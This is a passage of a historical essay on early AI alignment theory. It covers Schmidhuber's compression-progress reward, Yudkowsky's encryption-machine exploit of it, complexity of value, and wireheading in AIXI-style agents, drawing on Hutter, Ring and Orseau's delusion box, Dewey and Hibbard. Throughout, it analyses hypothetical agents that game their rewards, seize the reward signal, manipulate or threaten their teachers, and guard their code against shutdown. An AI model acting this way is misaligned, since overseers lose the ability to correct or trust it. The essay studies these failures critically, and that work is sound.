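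DeepMind also differed from the organisation Legg had proposed in that it was a single company building its own systems, not a parent supporting several competing teams. By late 2012 Thiel had decided not to invest any more because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Google bought the company in 2014.

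## Compression as a goal, and the claim that human values cannot be compressed

Legg and Hutter left people to choose an agent's rewards. Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as a reward that an agent can calculate for itself, and he thought it could explain curiosity, science, art and jokes. Yudkowsky used the same mathematics to argue that no short rule could capture what people care about, and that a powerful machine with a simple goal would therefore produce a future people would find worthless.

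### A reward for learning

In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, Schmidhuber (2007) began with an agent that keeps a record of everything it has sensed. He calculated that even a human brain might have room for this. With 10^10 neurons, 10^4 synapses per neuron and 3 bits per synapse, it could hold 3 × 10^14 bits. That is enough to record about 100,000 bits a second for a lifetime of 3 billion seconds.

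A compressor works through this record, looking for shorter ways to encode it. Let C(p, h) be the number of bits that compressor p needs for the history h. When learning turns an old compressor into a new one, the agent receives

```
reward = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)
```

Both compressors must encode the same history. Otherwise the agent would lose reward just for seeing something new, because a longer history usually takes more bits. A separate part of the agent, the controller, learns by reinforcement which actions lead to the most reward.

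Suppose a robot has a million bits of video of falling objects. It works out that they all accelerate at the same rate, which lets it store the video in 700,000 bits, so it earns 300,000 points. Watching more objects fall then earns it very little, since its compressor already handles them well. Sitting in a dark room also earns almost nothing, because the compressor soon reduces the black video to a few bits and can't improve on that. A screen full of static earns nothing because no compressor can shorten it.

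In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber explains that his first version of the idea, a 1990 system, earned reward for prediction errors, on the optimistic assumption that a predictor with large errors would go on to improve. An agent like that can watch static forever, because its predictions will always be wrong. In 1991 he began rewarding improvements in the predictor instead. A 1997 version had two programs bet against each other on the results of experiments, so each could win by finding patterns that the other had missed.

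Schmidhuber also built a theory of taste on this reward. In his account, something is beautiful to an observer who can encode it in few bits, and it stays interesting as long as the observer keeps finding shorter encodings. People don't want to hear a song for the eleventh time in a row, but they may also dislike music so unfamiliar that it sounds like noise. Newton's law of gravity was a great discovery because it shortened the description of every falling apple. Artists and comedians combine familiar things in ways that reveal a shared pattern. While learning to juggle three balls in front of a mirror, Schmidhuber noticed that he grinned whenever he made progress, and his daughter later grinned the same way when she first stood up.

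These examples make the theory appealing but hardly test it. Schmidhuber said his theory covers only the reward that comes from learning, which excludes many other sources of pleasure, such as a song's association with a first kiss. He did propose a test, in which people would learn to predict sequences of events and rate their enjoyment as they learned. If the theory is right, they would enjoy themselves most when their predictions were improving fastest.

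### The machine that reveals its key

Schmidhuber presented the theory at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference, where Hutter and Yudkowsky also spoke. Razib Khan, in *Singularity Summit 2009*, called the talk probably his favourite and praised Schmidhuber's humour. Khan doesn't mention the objection Yudkowsky raised from the audience.

In *The AI Alignment Problem* (2016), a talk at Stanford, Yudkowsky recalled agreeing with Schmidhuber that science helps compress what we observe. But he said that the way to get the highest possible score was to build something that encrypts streams of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key.

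Another account of the exchange adds that the machine must encrypt highly regular data, because decrypting random data would only produce more random data. The machine must also generate its keys internally, out of the agent's sight. If the agent knew the key in advance, it could compress the stream as it arrived, and there would be no progress left to reward.

Suppose the machine encrypts a billion zeros with a 256-bit key. Without the key, the output of a good cipher looks random, so the agent has to store all one billion bits, or 125 MB. Then the machine displays the key. The agent can now replace the stream with a program that contains the cipher, the key and an instruction to encrypt a billion zeros. This program takes a few thousand bits, so the agent earns almost a billion points.

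For comparison, the 2024 winner of the Hutter Prize saves about 7.1 billion bits when compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia. An agent would gain more than that from eight keys, each for a billion encrypted bits. An ordinary computer can encrypt that many bits in about a second, then start again with a new key. The agent doesn't get bored once it has learned how the cipher works, because it still can't predict the next key.

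The agent learns almost nothing from this. After each round, the shortest description of its history has grown by little more than the 256 bits of the new key. Its reward came from removing bits that the machine had just added. Subtracting the bits that new data adds from the reward would make the net reward for each round slightly negative, but it would do the same for most other new experiences, so the agent would get more reward by staying in the dark room.

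### Would a time limit stop it?

Anyone with unlimited computing power could find the key by trying every possibility, so it matters how Schmidhuber's definition treats computing time. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) examines this question using a similar trick that Steve Rayhawk had described to Looks in 2009. A program stretches a random seed of n bits into 2n random-looking bits and then reveals the seed. An agent that stores the seed instead of the sequence saves about n bits.

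Schmidhuber suggested two ways of measuring how well a history is compressed. The simpler one counts only the length of the program that reproduces the history. A short program can try every key and keep the one that reproduces the first few hundred bits of the stream. The search would take an extremely long time, but this measure ignores running time. The stream therefore counts as compressible from the start, and revealing the key earns no reward.

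The other measure also charges for running time:

```
cost = program length + log2(running time)
```

Halving the running time then counts the same as saving one bit, so a search through 2^n seeds adds about n bits. Looks calculated that learning the seed would save only about log2(n) bits, which is 8 bits when n is 256. His estimate may be too low, because the search program also has to store enough of the stream to recognise the right seed. Including that would raise the saving to a few hundred bits, which is still tiny compared with a billion.

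In theory, either measure blocks the trick, but both results assume that the agent can use the search program as its compressor. Schmidhuber's procedure would have to test that program by running it on the history, and a computer trying 10^18 keys a second would need more than 10^51 years to try all 2^256. A real agent would therefore have to keep the raw stream and would collect the full reward when the key appeared. Looks pointed out that Schmidhuber had designed the principle for agents with limited computing power, which are the ones the trick works on.

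Schmidhuber's rules about boredom don't help either. His agent loses interest in data that seems likely to stay incompressible, or that would take too much computation to compress. But an agent that had watched the machine for a while would know that the key always comes and that using it takes very little work.

His account of the ideal curious agent makes the problem worse. He gave the compressor ordinary limits but paired it with the best possible controller, such as AIXI or his own Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that doing so will increase its expected reward. He expected such a controller to focus on things that can't be compressed now but soon will be compressible. An encrypted stream whose key is about to appear fits that description.

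The theory's current form seems to have the same weakness. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, call something interesting if it leads the agent to expect further compression. They consider a new object most interesting when it makes older data easier to describe, or when older data makes it easier to describe. A revealed key makes the stored stream easier to describe. They also prove that the chance of further progress on a piece of data falls exponentially as the gap since the last breakthrough grows. This might persuade an agent to give up on a cipher it can't break, but the gap stays short when a machine reveals a key every second.

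Looks suggested giving different weights to compressing different kinds of data, with zero weight for pseudorandom sequences and positive weight for pictures of faces or the knowledge in books. This would stop the trick, but someone would have to supply weights that describe what people care about. Looks conceded that this made the principle "somewhat less elegant".

Looks also doubted that people maximise compression progress, even a weighted form of it, because they are too impatient. Experiments suggest that people value a reward r that is t days away at roughly r/(1 + t). They would take 10 points today over 15 tomorrow, because the 15 feel like only 7.5. If both rewards were ten days further off, the same people would prefer the 15. They will choose quick pleasures over a slower sequence that would teach them more. He thought this was why people like art that stops them from using up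 its rewards too soon.

### What Schmidhuber wanted machines to want

In his 2016 talk, Yudkowsky joked that Schmidhuber had "solved the friendly AI problem". In the other account of the exchange, Schmidhuber called compression progress the best and most moral goal for an AI. Both accounts come from Yudkowsky's side, and it isn't clear how Schmidhuber answered the objection. He had probably heard some version of it by 2010, since Looks thanked him for helpful discussion.

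Schmidhuber's proposal is more modest. He divides the agent's reward into an external part, which might come from a teacher or from bumping into a wall, and an internal part for compression progress. He wrote that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems that come from outside, and that curiosity helps them do so. With unlimited computing time, AIXI would discover for itself whenever curiosity was useful. A limited agent that rarely receives external reward might take far too long to discover this, so he recommended building curiosity in. He acknowledged that curiosity might be harmful and "kill the cat", but did not pursue the point.

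Even so, Yudkowsky's objection was fair. Schmidhuber's 2007 paper describes how intelligent agents function "or should function", and his mathematical analysis begins with an agent that gets no external reward. Adding one would not necessarily solve the problem. In Schmidhuber's example, the external and internal rewards are added together, so if a teacher gives 100 points for a good deed while the encryption machine gives a billion points a second, the agent will ignore the teacher.

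One LessWrong commenter defended the idea behind Schmidhuber's goal, saying that the encryption machine exposed a problem with agents that are part of the world they act on. An agent that makes puzzles for itself isn't learning about the world in the way Schmidhuber had in mind, but the reward formula doesn't exclude such puzzles, and the agent can exploit them without tampering with the calculation of its reward. Another commenter concluded more generally that literally maximising almost any quantity, even one that is good in moderation, would have horrible results.

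Schmidhuber still wants machines to choose what to learn without relying on human tastes. He and Herrmann describe a system that improves itself by repeatedly learning from data and generating new data, with no people filtering the results. They considered having a language model judge what is interesting, since such models have learned human opinions about that, but objected that what helps a person learn may not help a machine. Leaving out human judgment makes sense if the aim is fast learning, but it also removes one of the few things that might keep the machine's interests close to ours.

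### From a "critical string" to complexity of value

In 2003, Yudkowsky mentioned to Goertzel a "critical string", an early form of his claim that no short rule captures human values. He thought the string was too long to arise by chance, and that programmers would therefore have to copy it from existing people or repeat human evolution with impossible precision.

Under the universal prior, a random program contains a particular 100-bit string at a given place with probability 2^(−100), or about one in 10^30. Yudkowsky didn't say how long he thought the string for an ideal AI would be. He also considered an AI that would spare our lives but leave us wishing for a billion years that its programmers had written it slightly differently. More strings would produce such an AI, and they would be shorter, but he thought they were still too long to arise by chance. He expected this AI to be about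 as hard to build as an ideal one.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a machine will automatically become moral as it becomes more intelligent. It is weaker against Goertzel, who planned to teach his AI through feedback. A good teacher's feedback isn't random, and might be one way to copy the string from existing people. Yudkowsky's case against Goertzel therefore depended mainly on his other argument, that a selfish AI could appear to learn its lessons.

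The later definition on LessWrong uses the language of compression directly, describing complexity of value as "the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity", so a few simple rules cannot sum them up. The page quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake. The list, which ends with "etc.", includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, adventure and a good reputation.

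The LessWrong page acknowledges that some of what people do is easy to compress. The desire to survive explains many everyday actions, though not everything on Frankena's list. One hypothesis is that natural selection gave our ancestors many separate drives because each one helped them survive and reproduce. Those drives still operate even when they no longer serve that purpose, so there is no reason to expect them all to reduce to one thing.

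Yudkowsky presented the argument to researchers at the 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), he wrote that people commonly react to the problem by immediately proposing a simple design that they think will solve it, or by replying that constraining AI is undesirable or unnecessary. He argued that the problem could be solved but not simply, and he recommended that an AI learn human values in detail and use them as a starting point for further reflection. Schmidhuber and Looks were among the editors of the volume that published the paper.

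### The argument step by step

*Complexity of value*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, sets out the argument in more detail. It begins with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent machine can have almost any goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. A programmer therefore can't rely on intelligence to supply good goals. The essay *Ghosts in the Machine* makes a similar point about chess, where simply telling a processor to play well achieves nothing.

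The argument that this problem is hard also needs the claim that human values consist of many facts that don't follow from one another. If good goals were simple, programmers could just write them down. Arbital illustrates the claim with a programmer who tries to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. When the programmer objects that human relationships should be real, the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each of the programmer's answers adds something the AI couldn't have worked out from the earlier ones.

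A clever principle might still generate all these facts, as a short program generates the digits of π. Arbital argues that this is unlikely because most strings have no short description. Fewer than one in 10^23 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes.

But that calculation is about strings chosen at random, and human values aren't random. They come from evolution, culture and the shared circumstances of human life. English text comes from people too, and the contest programs compress it to about a ninth of its size. Better evidence that values can't be compressed is the failure of past attempts to find a simple principle behind them. Arbital mentions Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce all value to pleasure and cites Schmidhuber's theory as another warning. But these failures show only that people haven't found such a principle so far.

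The last claim is that value is fragile. If a complete description of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes, an AI with 950 of them might achieve none of the value, rather than 95 per cent of it. For example, it might understand everything about a good life except that someone has to be conscious to experience it. The comparison used on LessWrong is with a phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right doesn't connect you to someone who is 90 per cent similar to your friend.

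Whether value is this fragile depends on which part is missing. A future without consciousness might be worthless, but a future in which nobody cared about a good reputation could still be very pleasant. Similarly, a photograph can remain recognisable after compression removes much of its detail. Errors also matter more when the AI is powerful. A weak AI whose goals leave out novelty might recommend the same film twice, while a very powerful one might have everyone repeat a single perfect experience forever. The fragility claim is therefore more plausible for an AI that controls the whole future than for one that people can switch off or correct.

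If all these claims are true, no simple goal that programmers write by hand will achieve most of the possible value, or perhaps even a fifth of it. Arbital contrasts this with learning facts, which has a simple core because a mind that prefers simple hypotheses and updates them on evidence can apply the same method to any subject. That is why brains that evolved to find fruit could discover general relativity. An AI that gives good answers to a few moral problems may have no similar method for answering the next one. On this view, something close to Solomonoff's theory holds for beliefs, but values have no equivalent.

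### A short pointer to a long string

One reply is that a short description can pick out a long string. A ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits of information, but selecting one of 200 contacts on a phone takes fewer than 8. In the same way, "whatever these people would want if they thought about it carefully" might be a short description of very complicated values, and a programmer who can specify the people doesn't need to list everything they care about.

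Arbital's version of the thesis allows for much of this. It concerns an AI that has to be complete without observing people any further, and it holds only that there is no simple "non-meta" solution. It doesn't cover programs that learn from people, ask them about unclear cases or try to do what they mean. Yudkowsky's 2011 paper also recommended learning, so the objection doesn't refute his practical advice. But it does mean that complexity alone can't show that Friendly AI is hard to build, because the difficulty depends on whether anyone can write a reliable pointer to human values.

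The reply is more damaging to the LessWrong definition, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores computing time. Arbital considers a machine with only 100 internal states that simulates the evolution of a hundred billion intelligent species and picks one similar to humanity. If the machine uses two symbols, its complete description takes fewer than 2,000 bits (250 bytes), compared with 1,000 bytes in Arbital's example. Nobody knows whether a machine this small could do this, but if it could, human values would have low Kolmogorov complexity. Arbital excludes the machine because it would need unrealistic computing power and would create and discard vast numbers of conscious beings.

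The encrypted zeros also have a short description, but an agent without the key can't find it in any reasonable time. Human values might likewise have a short description that is useless to programmers. The thesis is easier to defend if it is limited to descriptions that people can find and computers can run. It is then a claim about the state of our knowledge, which may change, rather than about a mathematical property of the values themselves.

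Data about people might also make their values much easier to describe. A good friendship takes fewer words to explain to someone who has read a thousand novels than to someone who has never met a human being. The relevant quantity is then the extra information an AI needs after seeing the data. Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, have since made this a practical question. Arbital's concern about learning is that the training examples may leave some of the 1,000 bytes undetermined, as Hibbard's pictures of smiling people failed to rule out molecular smiley faces. Even a complete description would not be enough, because the AI would still have to pursue those values.

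A commenter on the Arbital page doubted that complexity mattered much. The commenter argued that even if everyone were certain they wanted only as much diamond as possible, it would still be foolish to commit irrevocably to one definition of that goal in the near future. Another participant replied that complexity matters if it affects ordinary tasks. If it is hard to make an AI paint all the cars pink without filling galaxies with pink cars, or to make it pause safely when someone presses a button, the problem arises long before anyone has to decide the future of humanity.

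MIRI's *AI Alignment*, an abridged transcript of the Stanford talk, has an example that supports this reply. A robot gets a score of 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. The score leaves out other things that the people who gave the robot this task care about, such as whether the workshop floods or someone dies. The robot also has a reason to keep pouring, because more water can always make it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. So people's other values matter even when the task is simple. But an AI might avoid both problems by limiting its effects and stopping when asked, which could require much less information than a full account of what people value.

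### Did anyone propose a simple goal?

Some readers thought Yudkowsky was attacking a position nobody held. When his 2011 paper appeared online, a LessWrong reader reposted a comment from another blog that called the belief in simple goals a "straw man". The commenter pointed out that even Hibbard had something complicated in mind when he proposed keeping people happy, although he hadn't explained it well.

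This is partly true. Hibbard wanted machines to learn from people what happiness was, and Schmidhuber's papers kept a place for external rewards. But the goal written into a program can be much simpler than what its author has in mind. Schmidhuber hoped for science and art, but his formula counted the bits saved by compression. Some people did look for a simple basis for morality. The LessWrong exchange *complexity based moral values* discussed basing morality on complexity, and one reply was that people do value complex things, but that this complexity is "a result, not a cause".

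Another LessWrong commenter questioned one of Yudkowsky's main examples, the value of novelty. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI without a sense of boredom might create a dull and worthless future. The commenter replied that almost any intelligent agent will avoid repeating itself, because getting stuck is a common way to fail. An agent that wants gold still has to explore, do science and build spaceships. Schmidhuber had similarly written that universal agents would discover curiosity for themselves whenever it helped.

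That explains why an agent would explore while it still had something useful to learn. Yudkowsky worried about what it would do afterwards. The commenter thought expanding through the galaxy would keep an agent exploring for a very long time, which may be right. But an agent that values novelty only as a means to getting gold will stop seeking novelty once it knows the best way to get gold. Arbital makes the same argument about freedom. A weak AI that cares only about happiness might give people more freedom because that makes them a little happier, but a very powerful one could make many brains as happy as possible without giving them any freedom.

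## Whether a reward-driven predictor would seize its reward, 2000 to 2016

Yudkowsky's argument about complex values was a warning to programmers who try to write down a machine's goal. Hutter's AIXI doesn't need them to do this, because people can hand out rewards and let the agent work out what earns them. This only helps if people keep control of the rewards. An agent might instead take control of the reward signal and ignore what the reward is for, which is called reward seizure or wireheading. The term "wireheading" comes from 1950s experiments in which rats neglected to eat so they could activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

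### What Hutter wrote about manipulation

Hutter himself raised the danger in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. Discussing robots rewarded by people, he wrote that a sufficiently intelligent agent might increase its reward by psychologically manipulating or threatening its human teachers. He called this a general problem with successful AI, since any intelligence superior to ours could manipulate us. He then considered an agent with no human teachers, whose rewards serve its survival. He wrote that AIXI "may directly hack into its reward feedback," but thought it would probably resist because hacking was unlikely to help it survive for long, and most people avoid hard drugs for a similar reason.

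The passage is hard to date exactly. It does not appear in the closing discussion of the April 2000 report that introduced AIXI, where Hutter treated training as a question of efficiency. He advised teachers to start with simple tasks and reward about half of the agent's answers, to make each reward as informative as possible. He gave much the same advice that December in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, again without mentioning manipulation. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* is dated 17 January 2003, but the version published in 2007 cites Hutter's 2005 book on AIXI, so he must have revised the paper. The book contains the same passage.

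He therefore probably wrote it between 2001 and 2005. Wei Dai's April 2002 message about agents that exploit their judges also used the comparison with drugs, but there is no evidence that it prompted the passage.

Hutter's reason for expecting AIXI to resist seizing its reward is weak. AIXI maximizes its total reward, and survival is useful only for getting more of it. Suppose a robot receives 0.6 points per cycle for keeping itself in good condition and can run for 1,000 cycles. If it leaves the reward signal alone, it gets 600 points. If it fixes the signal at 1 and lets its battery run flat after 100 cycles, it gets only 100, so AIXI would not choose that option. But it could also fix the signal and keep recharging, which would give it nearly 1,000. Unlike heroin, which damages an addict's ability to look after themselves, a false reward reading need not affect a robot's ability to plan.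 Hutter also offered no reason to expect the agent to hold back when people give the rewards.

### The 2012 dispute

In 2012 Yudkowsky published a reply to Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, who had suggested building AI as a tool rather than an agent. Yudkowsky wrote that Hutter, a rare exception among AI designers, had specified his agent precisely enough to realise, after talking to people from the Singularity Institute, that "AIXI would kill off its users and seize control of its reward button".

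A LessWrong commenter who knew Hutter slightly asked him about this. Hutter replied, "I never said that. These are mainly open questions." The commenter had also questioned Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, who had written that Yudkowsky's informal argument had convinced "the AIXI originators". Shulman had based this on part of a conversation he remembered overhearing between Yudkowsky and Schmidhuber at a Singularity Summit a few years earlier. He recalled pushback and later agreement, and thought the two might have misunderstood each other at first.

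Yudkowsky agreed that the denial should be public. He suggested that Hutter had accepted the point and later talked himself out of it, but admitted he might have misremembered. He offered to start again with Hutter in a recorded conversation. His most specific memory was that Hutter had responded to the worry by proposing a variant of AIXI with an extremely steep exponential discount on future rewards.

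Exponential discounting multiplies a reward's value by a fixed factor for each second of delay. If the factor is 1/100, a reward five seconds away counts for one ten-billionth as much as a reward now. In Yudkowsky's description, the agent would stay in its box and press its button unless it expected someone to disturb it in the next five seconds. It would have almost no reason to stop someone from switching it off in ten minutes, but it might still resist someone already reaching for the plug. It would also be useless for any task that takes more than a few seconds, like the agent in Legg's playground that never climbs the slide.

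The surviving accounts don't establish what Hutter said in private, because Shulman's memory concerns a different person and nobody else has confirmed Yudkowsky's story about the discounted agent. In print, Hutter had written by 2005 that agents might manipulate people, threaten them or hack their own rewards, but not that AIXI would kill its users. His February 2012 survey of the field cited the first formal paper on reward seizure but left open whether agents that seized their reward would kill people.

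Yudkowsky therefore had no good evidence for attributing to Hutter the conclusion that AIXI would be deadly, though he firmly believed it himself. In a related remark in *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, he wrote that if Hutter designed a "tool" AI, it would kill him "just like AIXI does".

### The delusion box

The formal paper that Hutter cited was *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), by Mark Ring of IDSIA and Laurent Orseau, a researcher in Paris. In it, they gave several relatives of AIXI what they called a delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. In each cycle, the agent sends out an ordinary action and a small program, which the box runs on the incoming observation before the agent receives it. At first the program changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with one that always reports the highest possible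 reward. The box stands for any shortcut an intelligent agent might find, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its rewards.

Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent had explored enough to be fairly sure the box existed. Let P be the probability it gives to that, let 1 be the highest reward, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box then earns it more than P on average. Leaving the box alone earns it less than P·r + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that it would get perfect rewards if there were no box. The reward-seeking agent will therefore start using the box no later than when

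```
P > 1 / (2 − r)
```

The agent needs to be two-thirds sure that the box exists if it normally earns 0.5, and about 91 per cent sure if it normally earns 0.9. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would not avoid the box either, because rewriting itself to use the box would increase its expected reward.

A goal-seeking agent gets a single point when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the point loses half its value with each step of delay. Suppose the agent needs ten steps to reach the goal, but only three to fake the right observations using a box that controls what it observes. Faking success then earns 128 times as much, so the agent will try to use the box even if it thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that the box exists.

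Of the agents Ring and Orseau studied, the prediction-seeking agent comes closest to turning the compression view into a goal. It earns a point each time it correctly predicts its next observation, and it can predict by Solomonoff induction. Each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities, by weight, so the number of mistakes it makes while learning about its world is roughly the number of bits needed to describe that world.

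Suppose a full description of the environment takes a million bits, but "there is a box that shows me whatever I choose" takes only a hundred. After about a hundred mistakes, the agent knows enough to use the box, but it could still make nearly a million more predicting the world outside. It can then set the box to show endless zeros and have no more trouble predicting what it sees. Hibbard gives the same reason in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), that the box's output is more predictable than the environment's.

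Falsifying its inputs harms the prediction-seeker more than the reward-seeker, which has to falsify only its reward and can still observe everything else. The prediction-seeker has to replace all its observations, so it can no longer observe the world. It then has a reason to stop learning, even though it started with the best known method of learning about the world.

The ability to predict can be a good measure of a passive system's intelligence but a bad goal for an agent that can choose what it observes. Solomonoff's predictor takes no actions, so it cannot choose easier data, and the compression contests fix the file in advance. If contestants could choose the file, they could win with one that is easy to compress, such as a gigabyte of zeros. Schmidhuber's reward for compression progress does not reward an agent for merely choosing easy data, but it is still vulnerable to Yudkowsky's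 encryption machine.

Ring and Orseau's last agent seeks knowledge. The less probable it considered a history beforehand, the more it values that history, so it looks for observations that rule out as many possible worlds as it can. It gains little from a box that shows only what its own program produces, and they argued that the ideal version would not use the box consistently. They concluded that this kind of agent might be best suited for building AGI, because it was the only one that behaved as designed.

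Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent is not necessarily safe, since an agent designed to learn everything could learn a lot from experiments on people. Hibbard objected that its goal was too specialised to help designers who want an AI to do something else. Ring and Orseau also assumed that the world is a deterministic program. In a world with real randomness, any particular long sequence of coin tosses is extremely improbable, so the agent might spend its time watching coins, much as Schmidhuber's 1990 agent could have watched static forever.

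Ring and Orseau called most of their results "statements" and "arguments" because not all were rigorous proofs. Their conclusion about reward-seekers has still been influential. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) cites it as the reason nobody can make AIXI solve arbitrary tasks.

### Would the agent stop there?

Some participants in the LessWrong discussions doubted that AIXI would seize its reward. One compared it to a program that searches for a proof of a theorem, which can't decide to prove an easier theorem, or give up proving theorems and be happy instead. Another commenter answered that AIXI doesn't need to change its goal to seize its reward. If it earns reward for camera images of a happy puppy, it could follow a puppy around or tape a printed picture of one to the lens. Both plans score well by the original rule, but the picture is more reliable.

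Other sceptics accepted that AIXI would take the reward but expected it to do nothing else afterwards. If every plan that includes pressing the reward button earns the maximum, no plan is better than just pressing it. One commenter thought AIXI would keep pressing the button until its electricity ran out, though it might cause a lot of damage before reaching it.

But how long the reward lasts also matters. A commenter imagined an asteroid that was going to destroy the machine in 2036. If the machine maximised its total reward, it would build a rocket to deflect the asteroid and then return to collecting its false reward. A person who plans to unplug the machine next year poses the same kind of threat.

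Ring and Orseau reached a similar conclusion in the second half of their paper, where they let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In their simplest case, the agent either keeps its original code or turns into a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to report zeros. The original agent can use the box to get full reward in every cycle as long as its code stays intact. Getting the most reward therefore requires only that it protect its code, so the best reward-seeker behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. It can protect itself while collecting the false reward because it still sends an ordinary action into the world in every cycle.

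Ring and Orseau described a "cruel dilemma" for the prediction-seeker. To live longer, it has to look out for danger, but looking at the world leads to prediction errors. The goal-seeker might first find a safe situation in which to use the box, perhaps by hiding, getting rid of threats or negotiating.

These results assume that the agent knows the environment can change its code. AIXI's formula has no term for its own hardware, and one sceptic argued that AIXI would not understand that unplugging it would end its rewards. It could learn that a loose wire lowers its reward, because it would still be running to observe the drop, but it could not learn from its own destruction. Shulman acknowledged in 2012 that nobody had proved what a real-world version of AIXI would do.

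An agent that understands its hardware therefore has a good reason to guard the reward it has seized, but it isn't clear that AIXI would understand its own hardware. Guarding the reward also might not mean killing people. Orseau said in an interview that once people can no longer threaten or force such an agent, it "will only consider us as tools". Whether it would kill them depends on whether killing is safer for it than hiding or bargaining. Yudkowsky's claim that AIXI would seize the button has much better support than his claim that it would kill its users.

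### Learning what to value

At the conference where Ring and Orseau presented the delusion box, Daniel Dewey proposed a different kind of agent. He argued that an agent dependent on human rewards would try to replace the humans with something that gave rewards more reliably. His alternative, the value learner, starts out unsure of its goal. It gives a probability to each of many utility functions, which are rules that score possible histories, and it updates these probabilities as it gains experience. It scores an action like this:

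```
value(action) = Σ_futures P(future | action) × Σ_U P(U | future) × U(future)
```

The new idea is in the second sum, where the agent judges each possible future by what it would believe about its goal if that future came about. This gives the agent a reason to find out what people want before it acts.

The LessWrong post *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone delivering a sandwich to you at home or at work. Suppose the drone assigns a 60 per cent probability to your wanting the sandwich at home, and a correct delivery is worth 1. Flying straight to your home is then worth 0.6 on average. Suppose the drone can also check where your car is before delivering, which subtracts 0.1. If the car always shows where you want the sandwich, this plan is worth 0.9.

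But the designers have to decide what counts as evidence about the goal, and the agent may be able to tamper with that evidence. If the drone's rule treats your car as proof of what you want, the drone could tow the car home, deliver the sandwich there, and be certain that it had done the right thing. Dewey showed how an agent could pursue an unknown goal, but he left the rule for learning that goal to the designers.

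Another objection came from an April 2011 Usenet thread named after Dewey's paper, *Learning What to Value*. Tyler (2011) called the paper one of the most important he had come across lately. Curt Welch replied that any real value learner needs hardware to calculate its values, and that a sufficiently intelligent agent could alter that hardware, whatever the designers call it, because it is part of the physical world. He concluded that wireheading was always a possibility.

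Welch was right that the agent might be able to alter the hardware, but that ability doesn't give it a reason to. An agent that judges the future by its present values would refuse to change them, just as Yudkowsky would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people. An agent that only tries to make the calculator show a high number will change the calculator. A designer would have to make sure that the finished machine is the first kind of agent, and Dewey's equations don't provide a way to do that. Welch thought designers might tie the reward so closely to the rest of the machine that tampering would break it, and he expected an arms race between such safeguards and growing intelligence.

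### Utility functions about the world

In 2006 Hibbard had defended reinforcement learning against Yudkowsky, but five years later he accepted that reward-seekers would delude themselves and looked for another way to define an agent's goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed that the agent first use its observations and actions to learn a model of the world, then calculate utility from the state of that model. Hibbard compared this with how he cared about his dogs. He couldn't see them, but he was satisfied because he believed they were resting in the kitchen. A film on television would change what he saw without changing that belief.

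Hibbard tested the idea on a world of three bits. At each step, the second bit takes the first bit's old value, and the third takes the second's old value. The first bit becomes 1 if the old second and third bits differed and 0 if they were equal, but one time in a hundred this result is flipped. The agent observes the first and third bits, and its goal is to guess the hidden second bit. It can also overwrite both observations, which serves as its delusion box.

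The two visible bits usually repeat a sequence of seven steps. Two bits have only four possible combinations, so the agent can infer that there is something it can't see. Hibbard argued that the agent would very probably learn the correct rules with enough training, and he used a short computer program to check that no equally simple set of rules would produce the same sequence.

Once the agent has learned the rules, it has a reason to keep observing. If it overwrites its observations, it has to infer the hidden bit from what it last saw, and at each step there is a 1 per cent chance that the pattern changes. After 50 steps, the chance that the pattern has continued uninterrupted is only about 60 per cent. Hibbard proved that the agent would therefore leave the delusion box alone.

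He acknowledged that he had analysed only examples and had not proved that a broad class of agents would behave the same way. His argument also assumes some randomness in the world, because an agent that has learned a completely predictable world no longer needs to observe it. The example makes accurate observation unusually valuable, since the agent's only goal is to guess a hidden bit. An agent that wants someone to be healthy cares about accuracy only because it helps the agent act. It still gains nothing by showing itself a false picture of health if it remembers making the picture.

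The larger problem is how to connect the goal to the model. Nobody knows in advance what the agent's model will look like, so the designer has to provide a description and hope it matches the right part of the model. In Hibbard's example, an agent with the goal of keeping John Smith healthy must find both John Smith and his health in its own model. This is harder for an agent like AIXI, whose hypotheses are programs that predict sensory data. A programmer may not know which part of such a program represents a person, or whether any part does.

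In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard acknowledged that his approach needs an accurate model, but argued that an agent without one will fail in much simpler ways. He gave the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself trying to dry his hair. This is a fair answer to worries about bad models, but a perfect model can still contain smiley faces as well as people, and the description of the agent's goal might match the faces instead of the people.

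### Hutter returns to the problem

Hutter's later work with Tom Everitt dropped the suggestion that AIXI would probably resist. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) begins with an agent that earns reward for winning at chess. They write that a sufficiently intelligent agent will realise it can just change its sensors to report the maximum reward, but they don't mention it killing its users.

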